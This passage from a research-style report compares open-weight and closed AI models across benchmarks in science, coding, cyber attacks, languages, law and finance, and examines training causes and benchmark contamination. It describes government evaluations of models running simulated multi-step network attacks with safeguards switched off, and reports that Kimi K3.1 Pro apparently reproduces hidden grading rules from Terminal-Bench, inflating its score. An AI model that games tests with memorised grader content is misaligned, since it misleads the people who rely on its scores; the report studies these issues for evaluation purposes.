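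The hacking score is poor evidence on whether DeepSeek is unusually weak at hacking. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the challenges and estimated its results on the rest with item response theory, the method it also uses for its overall ability scores. Those estimates are based on the assumption that DeepSeek has a single level of ability.

The mix of easy and hard tasks in each test can also change the ratio. CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any single task are about 14 times DeepSeek's, yet no finite ratio in the table comes close to 14. For example, suppose the ratio is 14 on every task, and DeepSeek solves half of a test's tasks 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. DeepSeek scores 50%. GPT-5.5 solves nearly all the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, so it scores 56%. The ratio for the whole test is only 1.3, the same as on FrontierScience.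 A test gives a ratio near 14 only if most of its tasks are of similar difficulty.

The gap is also uneven for GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, so the unevenness isn't peculiar to open-weight models. CAISI put GPT-5.4 mini's overall ability slightly below DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5's ratios against it are 1.3 on FrontierScience, 1.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, 5.1 on PortBench and 5.2 on the hacking challenges, almost the same as against DeepSeek. Either some tests separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply than others do, or small closed models and open-weight models have the same weak spots. Deciding between these explanations would take results for each task, not just averages.

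In a reversal, the model that is clearly weaker on one test is clearly stronger on another. This is better evidence, because the mix of tasks can't explain it.

### A second open-weight model

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) added a newer open-weight model and more closed ones. The gap was again near zero on maths contests. On the other tests it depended a lot on which closed model GLM-5.2 was up against:

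| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Ratio, Opus 4.8 | Ratio, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| PortBench | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 2.3 | 2.5 |

GLM-5.2 looks close to GPT-5.5 at fixing bugs and far behind it at rewriting programs, just as DeepSeek did. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is the same size on both tasks. Much of the contrast therefore comes from GPT-5.5, which is worse than Opus 4.8 at fixing bugs and much better at rewriting programs.

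Comparing against the best closed model on each test gives larger gaps overall than using either closed model for every test. The gap is then 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified, where Opus 4.8 scores highest, and 36 points on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 does. This is the right comparison for someone who can switch between closed models, but for someone who subscribes to only one, the relevant figures are in that model's column.

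In the two hacking tests, CAISI ran the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on and may refuse such work, so a member of the public could see a smaller gap than the table shows, or none.

### Large differences inside one field

The clearest reversal is between Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench Science. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the first, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). On the second, it reports 38.1% for Kimi, 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for Astra. Converted to odds, Kimi's score is 1.4 times Astra's on the first test, while Astra's is 3.5 times Kimi's on the second.

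Franzen (2026) warns in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that these figures don't come from one controlled trial. Moonshot combined its own runs with scores from elsewhere, and the agent software differed. But others have found much the same. In Artificial Analysis's results, Kimi led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%. On the science test, Kimi trailed Opus 5.5 by about 25 points in the figures from Moonshot, Amazon and Artificial Analysis. Terminal-Bench Science has only 70 tasks, so a difference of up to about 16 points could be chance, but Astra's lead of 30 points is well beyond that.

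Scores on this test have been rising very fast, so a gap of 25 or 30 points need not mean a long lag. In Terminal-Bench's first published results for the science tasks, which used three trials per task, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0% and Kimi K3 scored below 10%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 38.1% would have put it first in that table, if the set-ups were comparable.

The size of the gap can also differ between two versions of a test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, Kimi scored 52% and Opus 5.5 scored 61% in results from Artificial Analysis that Franzen cites. On the newer HLE-Diamond, Kimi scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. Harder questions alone would have lowered both scores, but Opus 5.5's score rose, so the newer version must also contain a different kind of question, or the way of testing must have changed.

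The gap is just as uneven in software engineering. On SWE-Marathon, a test of extended coding, Moonshot reports scores of 51.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 46.3% for Opus 5.5. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a test called sudo L7, whose 60 tasks require an agent to choose an architecture, spot hidden risks and recognise when working code shouldn't be shipped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%, Opus 5.5 45.6% and Kimi 16.7%. Surge AI sells data to AI developers, so it has some interest in tests that show models' weaknesses. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, slightly less than Kimi, so the gap isn't simply between open and closed models.

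### Hacking

Government institutes have studied the gap in cyber security more closely than in most other fields, and have tried to measure it in months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran open-weight and closed models on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. This held at all four levels, though only eight tasks were at expert level. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind.

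AISI also ran the models on simulated attacks, in which an agent has to work through a whole network by itself. The main one has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier for hacking even when it was new.

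Both open-weight models were further behind on the long attacks than on the narrow tasks. AISI treats the lag on the long attacks as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell why a model stalled. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even a complete run doesn't show that a model could attack a well-protected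 company.

The same assessment shows how much the scoring rule matters. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress on each of its 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 didn't reach the most serious outcome on any of the tasks, and the most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 on average. A defender who worries only about complete attacks would see a much larger gap than the overall score suggests. (The institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's general hacking ability has a wide margin of error, because it uses ExploitBench alone.)

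Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows a similar split. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known weaknesses, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Both comparisons come from Z.ai, but it has little reason to exaggerate how far its model trails on ExploitBench.

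*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch reports a four-month gap on its general index, so the gap of six to seven months on hacking suggests that open-weight models are unusually far behind on that task. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. The model's overall ability matched that of a closed model from December 2025, six months earlier, while its hacking ability matched that of one from February, four months earlier.

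Part of the disagreement is about which date to measure the lag from. Epoch counted back from October. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to release the weights two weeks later. Counting back from then, the lag on Epoch's hacking index is between four and five months, close to what CAISI and AISI found for GLM-5.2 when it was released. So the evidence doesn't show that the lag is longer on hacking than in general.

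### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon, which is about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind. Closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that a closed model's horizon is longer by a factor of

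2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

An open-weight model 4.4 months behind Opus 4.6 would therefore have a horizon of about seven hours.

Mozilla says that either kind of model can do tasks of under eight hours, and that neither can do tasks of more than twelve. That makes the boundary much sharper than it is. At its time horizon a model still fails half the time, and its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose each model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, and that its odds change smoothly with length. The success rates would then be:

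| Length of task | Horizon of 12 hours | Horizon of 6.9 hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 84% | 5 points |
| 8 hours | 59% | 47% | 12 points |
| 12 hours | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| 40 hours | 26% | 18% | 8 points |

The gap in points is largest near the two horizons, but the odds ratio is 1.6 in every row. A fit like this assumes that length affects both kinds of model the same way, so it can't show whether open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer.

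AISI's simulated attacks suggest that open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks. This could happen even if they have no special weakness with length, because each step is another chance to fail. On a task where a model must get all 32 steps right, one that succeeds at 99% of steps will finish 72% of the time, and one that succeeds at 96% will finish 27% of the time. On a maths contest, scores of 99% and 96% looked almost the same. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so the effect is usually weaker.

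Tests of long coding tasks don't show a consistent pattern, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on SWE-Marathon, which would be unlikely if open-weight models were generally weak at long tasks. Mozilla also found that open-weight models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the horizons would be equal in about eleven months. Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and small errors in the two rates would change that estimate a lot.

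### Languages other than English

Percentages can also make the gap look larger than it is in less common languages. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used the same 321 prompts in English and in 14 Indian languages to test whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as including a given word or writing a set number of paragraphs. In English, Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.3% and its open-weight Gemma 3 27B scored 88.2%, a gap of 7 points. Averaged over the Indian languages, they scored 90.0% and 76.1%, a gap of 14 points.

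Both models did worse in the other languages. The gap in points doubled, but the odds ratio rose only from 2.7 to 2.8, so Gemma's odds of success fell by about the same proportion as the closed model's.

That isn't true of every open-weight model. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 91.6% in English, better than Gemma, but averaged only 72.0% in the Indian languages. Gemini's odds were 1.9 times Llama's in English and 3.5 times in the Indian languages. Someone choosing by English scores would have picked Llama over Gemma, which would be the wrong choice for a user in Tamil Nadu. Gemma and Gemini come from the same company, which may help explain why they respond so similarly to a change of language.

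*Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested languages with even less text online. It had 19 models translate Bible verses between English and 43 Ghanaian languages, and scored each translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with an existing one. The best closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 26.9, and the best open-weight one, Kimi K2, averaged 20.9. No model was good enough to rely on, so a user might reasonably choose neither of these two.

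Both studies used models that are now old, and the open-weight models in the Indian study were small. The studies are therefore better evidence that the gap can vary with language than of how large it is now.

### Patterns that recur

Moonshot, Amazon and Artificial Analysis all found that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by about 25 points on Terminal-Bench Science, so the gap is unlikely to be one evaluator's mistake. But all three used the same 70 tasks, and anything unusual about those tasks would affect all three results. Kimi K3.1 Pro also trails Opus 5.5 on research-level physics and expert questions, so the gap on hard science probably isn't limited to this one test.

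Other results also point to a small gap on ordinary programming work. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI found a small gap for two open-weight models, at least compared with GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches or beats Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, SWE-Marathon and Amazon's run of DeepSWE.

Evidence of a large gap is more mixed for writing or rewriting whole programs. PortBench and Amazon's run of ProgramBench both show one, using different models and tasks. However, Mozilla, relying mostly on results from developers, lists ProgramBench among the tests that Kimi K3 won over the summer. The results could differ because Amazon counted programs that were almost right, or because it compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a newer closed model.

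The gap in office work has narrowed quickly. In September, Mozilla named professional knowledge work as an area where closed models still had an edge, because Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means evaluators would prefer the closed model's work about 63% of the time. By late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 20 points behind Opus 5.5, which lowers that figure to 53%. On a test of work across business software, Kimi was slightly ahead of Opus 5.5, 73% to 70%.

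Those results don't fit well with what Epoch AI found when it gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, including graphics, short research reports and data tools. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and one attempt at each task. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined tasks, where the best closed models did well. Eleven tasks from one employer can't overturn the results of the larger tests, but they are a reason not to assume that a near tie on standard office tasks will hold in a particular office.

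Some of the largest gaps were each measured on only one test. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly, using 60 photos from three builds. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts scattered through a text of about a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%, an odds ratio of nearly 12, which is larger than any in CAISI's tables. That result matters to anyone who needs a model to search long documents, but it compares only two models, both from the first half of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in a single release, so a newer open-weight model could have closed much of the long-text gap.

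## Why training makes the gap uneven

Open-weight models do best on work for which their developers can get plenty of good training material. This section covers five reasons why some kinds of work have more of that material than others. Three are training steps (reinforcement learning, copying from a stronger model, and deliberately removing a skill), which developers and researchers have tested by comparing models trained with and without them. The evidence for the fourth, model size, comes from experiments on small, old models. The effect of the fifth, private data in law, health and finance, is inferred from scores.

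### Tasks that a computer can check

A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then shapes what it does with that knowledge. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make whatever worked more likely.

To do this at scale, developers need environments, each made up of a task, the tools for doing it, and a check for whether an attempt succeeded. For coding, a developer can take a public project, restore the code from before programmers fixed a bug, and ask the model to repair it. The model makes several attempts, and the computer runs the project's tests on each one, so nobody has to read the code. Training then adjusts the weights to favour the steps that led to a pass.

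In the common version of this method, the model learns from the difference between its good and bad attempts, so a task is useful only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If a model makes eight attempts at a task and succeeds half the time, the chance of a mixture is 99%. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, so most of the attempts are wasted. Developers therefore need a large supply of tasks that the model can already do some of the time.

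Code and maths gained first because a computer can check a numerical answer or run a test with very little compute and, as Lambert points out, GitHub holds vast amounts of public code. In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek describes training a pre-trained model further using only reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

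Checking financial or legal work takes more effort. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) describes a test for agents that do the work of a junior analyst, and it is built much like a training environment. The agent gets six tools, including a calculator and a search of American company filings, and has two hours per question. Three AI models grade the answer against a list of checks, and an answer that fails any "dealbreaker" check gets no credit. The grading is automatic, but financial experts had to help write the questions and decide what a good answer must contain.

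Two recent open-weight models show how uneven the gains from training can be. Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains", and reports consistent gains in every domain. But in *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rises from 17% for K3 to 64% for K3.1 Pro, while scores fall from 46% to 38% on legal research and from 33% to 25% on corporate tax questions.

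Moonshot changed both the training data and the amount of training, and it hasn't published how much went to each field, so the cause of the drops is uncertain. The scores could also have dropped without any loss of legal knowledge. Vals AI found that GPT-6.1 Terra, a closed model, lost marks on legal and tax questions because it often didn't commit to a conclusion that the facts supported. More training on other work could have made Kimi's answers worse in a similar way. Still, the results show that a large gain on command-line tasks need not carry over to law or tax.

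Developers who are behind can buy environments for less than the leaders pay. Most of the cost of an environment is in making it, so a seller can sell it again for very little. According to Lambert, the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and the laboratories following them, often in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. He thinks people who attribute Chinese progress mainly to copying from American models overlook this. Lambert knows the industry well, but he gives no prices and is the only source for the resale claim.

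Developers can buy practice material, though. Vals AI licenses 450 questions in the style of its Finance Agent test. Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) lists another 340 questions, about credit agreements, as "available for purchase to evaluate and improve your own models". Developers can also build their own environments to resemble a public test, which Cloutier and colleagues consider easy.

### Removing a skill on purpose

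Training a model to write code can also make it better at breaking into computers. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), a newsletter post about the model's launch, the AI researcher Andreas Maier writes that Moonshot found the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before releasing the weights, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

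Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and gave the agent three attempts to run its own code on the target. Constantin reports the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
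| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but they undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Either Moonshot's filter missed a lot of security material, or most of the skill came from learning to code. If it was the second, a developer can't remove much more hacking ability without also making the model worse at programming.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid advancing AI's hacking abilities with an open release, which is a more modest aim than making the model safe. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Because of the cuts, K3.1 Pro came second among open-weight models on this test, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it would otherwise have beaten.

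Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Moonshot hasn't released the version without the cuts. But a company that wanted to exaggerate its caution would probably have reported a bigger effect. So a small part of Kimi's gap on hacking results from its developer's choice, and a fair reading of hacking scores has to allow for that.

### Copying from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3.

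People hoped early on that distillation would close the gap at almost no cost. In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

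The researchers made two kinds of training data. The broad kind mixed conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from a site for sharing ChatGPT dialogues. The narrow kind imitated Natural Questions, a test of facts found on Wikipedia. The researchers started with ten questions and answers from it and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them.

The models trained on the broad data looked very good at first. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

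On tests with right answers, the broad data didn't help. Gudibande and colleagues tried general knowledge, programming and factual questions, and the models did no better than before the imitation training, or did worse. The narrow data worked much better on the one task it covered:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 17 | 20 |
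| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow data, similar to the test | 22 | 27 |

(These are scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.)

Training on the narrow data closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger model and ChatGPT, while training on the much larger and more varied collection widened the gap by 5 points. Gudibande and colleagues argue that this kind of training mostly teaches a model how to present what it has already learned. Their broad data was perhaps a thousandth the size of a model's pre-training data, so it could add little knowledge.

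It was enough to teach style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did so 13% of the time, and the model with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. Nearly all the imitation models' answers had an authoritative tone. In one example, both ChatGPT and the imitator explained a technique from machine learning with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, and the imitator's was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss that. (Gudibande and colleagues had left coding questions out of the human comparison because the workers couldn't judge them reliably.)

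The experiment is now dated. The models were tiny by current standards, the copied answers were mostly ordinary chat, and the models learned only to imitate them. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that cleverer ways of collecting data, or using the stronger model as a judge during training, might work better.

Distillation has since worked very well for reasoning. In the R1 report, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of R1, most of them worked solutions to reasoning problems. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba trained this way scored 72.6% on the same 2024 AIME. The same base model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

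This fits the part of the 2023 result about narrow tasks. The examples were mostly maths, code and similar problems, and the smaller model already had a lot of mathematical knowledge, which it learned to use from the worked solutions. Distillation can also make later reinforcement learning more productive, since a model that has copied some successful solutions will solve more of its practice tasks. But DeepSeek's comparison is not evidence that copied answers can give a model detailed knowledge of tax law. DeepSeek could also see the teacher model's full reasoning. Developers of closed models often show customers only a summary, which makes those models harder to copy.

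Distillation probably narrows the gap most on the tasks that the copied examples cover. How much it contributed to any current open-weight model is unknown, because developers rarely publish all the sources of their training data.

### Model size and factual recall

A model can answer a factual question from memory only if it has stored the fact in its weights, and larger models have room for more facts. Skills need less room, because the same methods for finding bugs apply to many programs and an agent can look up the details as it works.

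Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model steadily improved results, while adding more imitation data did not. In the table above, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 3 points higher on Natural Questions than the 7-billion-parameter model before any imitation training. However, they used size as a stand-in for base model quality, and better pre-training data could also have helped.

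Current results are consistent with this idea but don't test it directly. The American developer Thinking Machines recently released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters that can run on a laptop. According to Vals AI, it tied with Claude Opus 5.5 at 75% on CyberBench, a hacking test, but scored 46% on Vals AI's general index of professional work, where Opus 5.5 scored about 70%. A small model can therefore match a leading one on a specific skill and still be far behind on a broader mix of tasks, although that mix tests more than memory.

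The most direct figures on recall come from *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026), an essay by the investment firm Gradient. It cites an Artificial Analysis test in which Kimi K3 correctly answered 70% of questions about software engineering, but only 38% of those about law and 38% of those about health. Claude Fable 5 answered 61% correctly across all subjects. Gradient treats this as evidence that open models are behind in professional fields, but the essay gives scores by subject only for K3. If Fable also scores much lower on law than on software engineering, the gap between the models could be the same in both subjects.

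Size alone is unlikely to explain K3's weakness in law, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model when it came out. Its training data may have included less high-quality material on law than on technical subjects. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't check whether size explains the difference in recall.

Looking facts up reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On Vals AI's test of American immigration law, models met 64% of the graders' requirements on established law but 7% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. With web search, the best model met 43% of the requirements on recent rules. The problem affects closed models as well as open-weight ones, because most of the new rules came too late to be in the training data.

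### Will open models fall behind in specialised fields?

In April 2026, Lambert argued that open-weight models would struggle as AI work moved beyond coding. The industry changes its main focus every 12 to 18 months, and closed laboratories had started training models for accounting, law and healthcare. These fields require expertise and often access to specialised software. Their data is also more private than code, so laboratories trying to catch up would find it harder to get. OpenAI and Anthropic need a clear lead to keep their revenue growing, so they have a strong reason to move into new fields once others catch up in the old ones.

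Private data could help closed models in two ways. Their developers can pay experts to write tasks and correct answers. Gradient, which invests in companies that would benefit if expertise remained scarce, estimates that laboratories spend at least $10–15 billion a year on this. Closed developers can also learn from the answers that customers reject or correct, where their terms allow it. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see this feedback when a law firm runs the model on its own computers. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them consists of scores, which could have other causes.

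Lambert admitted that there was very little evidence about these newer fields, but the available evidence fitted his view. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on the day he published his argument, and Vals AI's *Kimi K2.6* (2026) ranks it fourth among all models at fixing software bugs but nineteenth on both the financial agent and case law tests.

The gap in finance then narrowed quickly. Two weeks later, DeepSeek V4 was fourth on the same financial test, with 60.4% against 64.4% for the leader, Claude Opus 4.7 (Vals AI, *Finance Agent v1.1*, 2026). By July, Kimi K3 was third on the whole Vals Index with 74.7%, less than half a point behind Claude Fable 5.

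The index covered only finance and coding when it showed that near tie, so the result may not refute Lambert. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) records that the company removed its law test in May, because the best models had saturated it, and brought law back in August with harder tests. One of the finance tests, CorpFin, asks about credit agreements that are often longer than 200 pages. Claude Opus 5 led with 73.2% and K3 scored 71.6%, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of 858 questions. CorpFin also gives the model the text it needs, so scores depend more on careful reading than on knowledge of finance.

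K3 did less well outside the index. Gradient cites Vals AI's results from late July, in which K3 scored 44% on legal research and Opus 5 scored 55%. K3 ranked 18th of 76 models at medical coding, which means assigning standard codes to diagnoses and treatments, and 33rd of 90 on mortgage tax documents. Opus 5 ranked first on both. The medical result is a single ranking on a clerical task, so it is weak evidence of how open-weight models would do at diagnosis.

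By November there were better results for law, tax and finance. The table combines scores from the Vals Index and Vals AI's announcements. The first three models are open-weight and the last two are closed.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Inkling 2 Small | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 17% | 64% | 13% | 65% | 62% |
| Code migration | – | 60% | – | 81% | 76% |
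| Financial analysis | – | 61% | 68% | 68% | 69% |
| Legal research | 46% | 38% | – | 50% | 56% |
| Long legal assignments | 13% | 12% | 22% | 9% | 20% |
| Corporate tax | 33% | 25% | 39% | 44% | 55% |

Lambert's forecast was wrong about financial analysis, at least on this test, where Inkling 2 Small is level with Opus 5.5. It was more accurate on corporate tax and legal research, where Gemini 4 Neon is well ahead of all the open-weight models shown. On long legal assignments, Inkling 2 Small beats both closed models.

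Kimi K3.1 Pro's largest gap with Opus 5.5 is 21 points, in code migration (moving a program to another language) rather than in a specialised profession. Inkling 2 Small has nearly the opposite profile, with strong results in finance and very weak ones on Terminal-Bench. So open-weight models aren't all good at code and bad at everything else. Their developers seem to have chosen to train for different things.

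Closed models vary as much. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 24% on corporate tax, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first on Vals AI's general index but twentieth on its legal one. A law firm that assumed any leading closed model would beat any open-weight one could easily choose the weaker model.

The finance results count against Lambert's forecast more than against his reasoning. He expected followers to keep up wherever someone could build a training environment that resembled the test, and in finance they could buy practice questions from the company that ran the test. The same may happen in legal and tax work. But building a benchmark for a field requires turning its work into tasks that can be graded reliably, which is also most of what a training environment requires. If Lambert is right, open-weight models will be furthest behind on work that nobody has yet turned into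 a test, and benchmark scores will understate that gap.

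## Public tests, private tests and who chooses them

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two organisations used different tests, so both could have reported their results honestly. Someone deciding whether to use the model still needs to know which tests are the better guide.

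Test scores can overstate a model's ability for several reasons. The training data may have included the test questions or their answers, which is called contamination. The developer may have trained the model on very similar tasks, so that it does better on the test than on slightly different work. The developer may also have run many tests and published the most favourable results. All of this can happen with closed models too, so it changes the measured gap only if it raises the scores of one group of models more than the other.

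### Contamination

People copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets where developers collect training text. This makes the questions hard to keep out of training data, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies isn't enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and text from other models can carry the same content. A teacher model that has memorised answers can also pass them on through distillation.

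The clearest proof of contamination is a model that writes out the test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested for this in four open-weight base models, which have had pre-training but little or no post-training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next questions in the test, in order, with the correct answers, and reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from the original. It leaked 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

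When Qin and colleagues marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85 to 69, and it went from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. The adjustment, which cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 4%, is harsh because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But a low count of leaked questions doesn't prove that the training data was clean, because a model can memorize a question without reproducing it.

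These results show that contamination can change how open-weight models rank, but they don't measure its effect on the gap with closed models, whose developers rarely publish a base model that outsiders could check.

The evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro matters more for the gap, because its near tie with Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is one of the strongest results for any open-weight model. Terminal-Bench grades each task with hidden tests. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that 23% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's attempts included rules from these tests, as if they were part of its instructions. None of the attempts by its predecessor, Kimi K3, did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule. Qin and colleagues followed up this report.

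Qin and colleagues got similar results. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't say how high or low each voice may go. When they asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four of the vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Choirs have conventional ranges, so a good guess might explain this one case. It wouldn't explain the difference between the two models across the benchmark. K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while working, and K3 on one. When the researchers started the model's reasoning for it and asked for its instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 of 66 tasks. (An automatic judge did the counting, so some of these may be errors.)

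If K3.1 Pro had failed every task on which it wrote out a hidden rule while working, its score would have fallen by up to 14 points, from about 66% to 51%. It would then be well behind Opus 5.5 but still far ahead of K3, which scored 13–17%. The rules' true effect could be smaller, because K3.1 Pro might have solved some of those tasks without them, or larger, because it may use rules that it doesn't write out. Qin and colleagues didn't run this check on any closed model, so Opus 5.5's score could be inflated too.

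The evidence of contamination in closed models is better for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from popular public software. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested three closed models and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. Experts revealed each bug report to the model a piece at a time, without showing it any code, and looked for details it could only have remembered. Every model showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled specifics of the actual fix or the tests on more than 18%.

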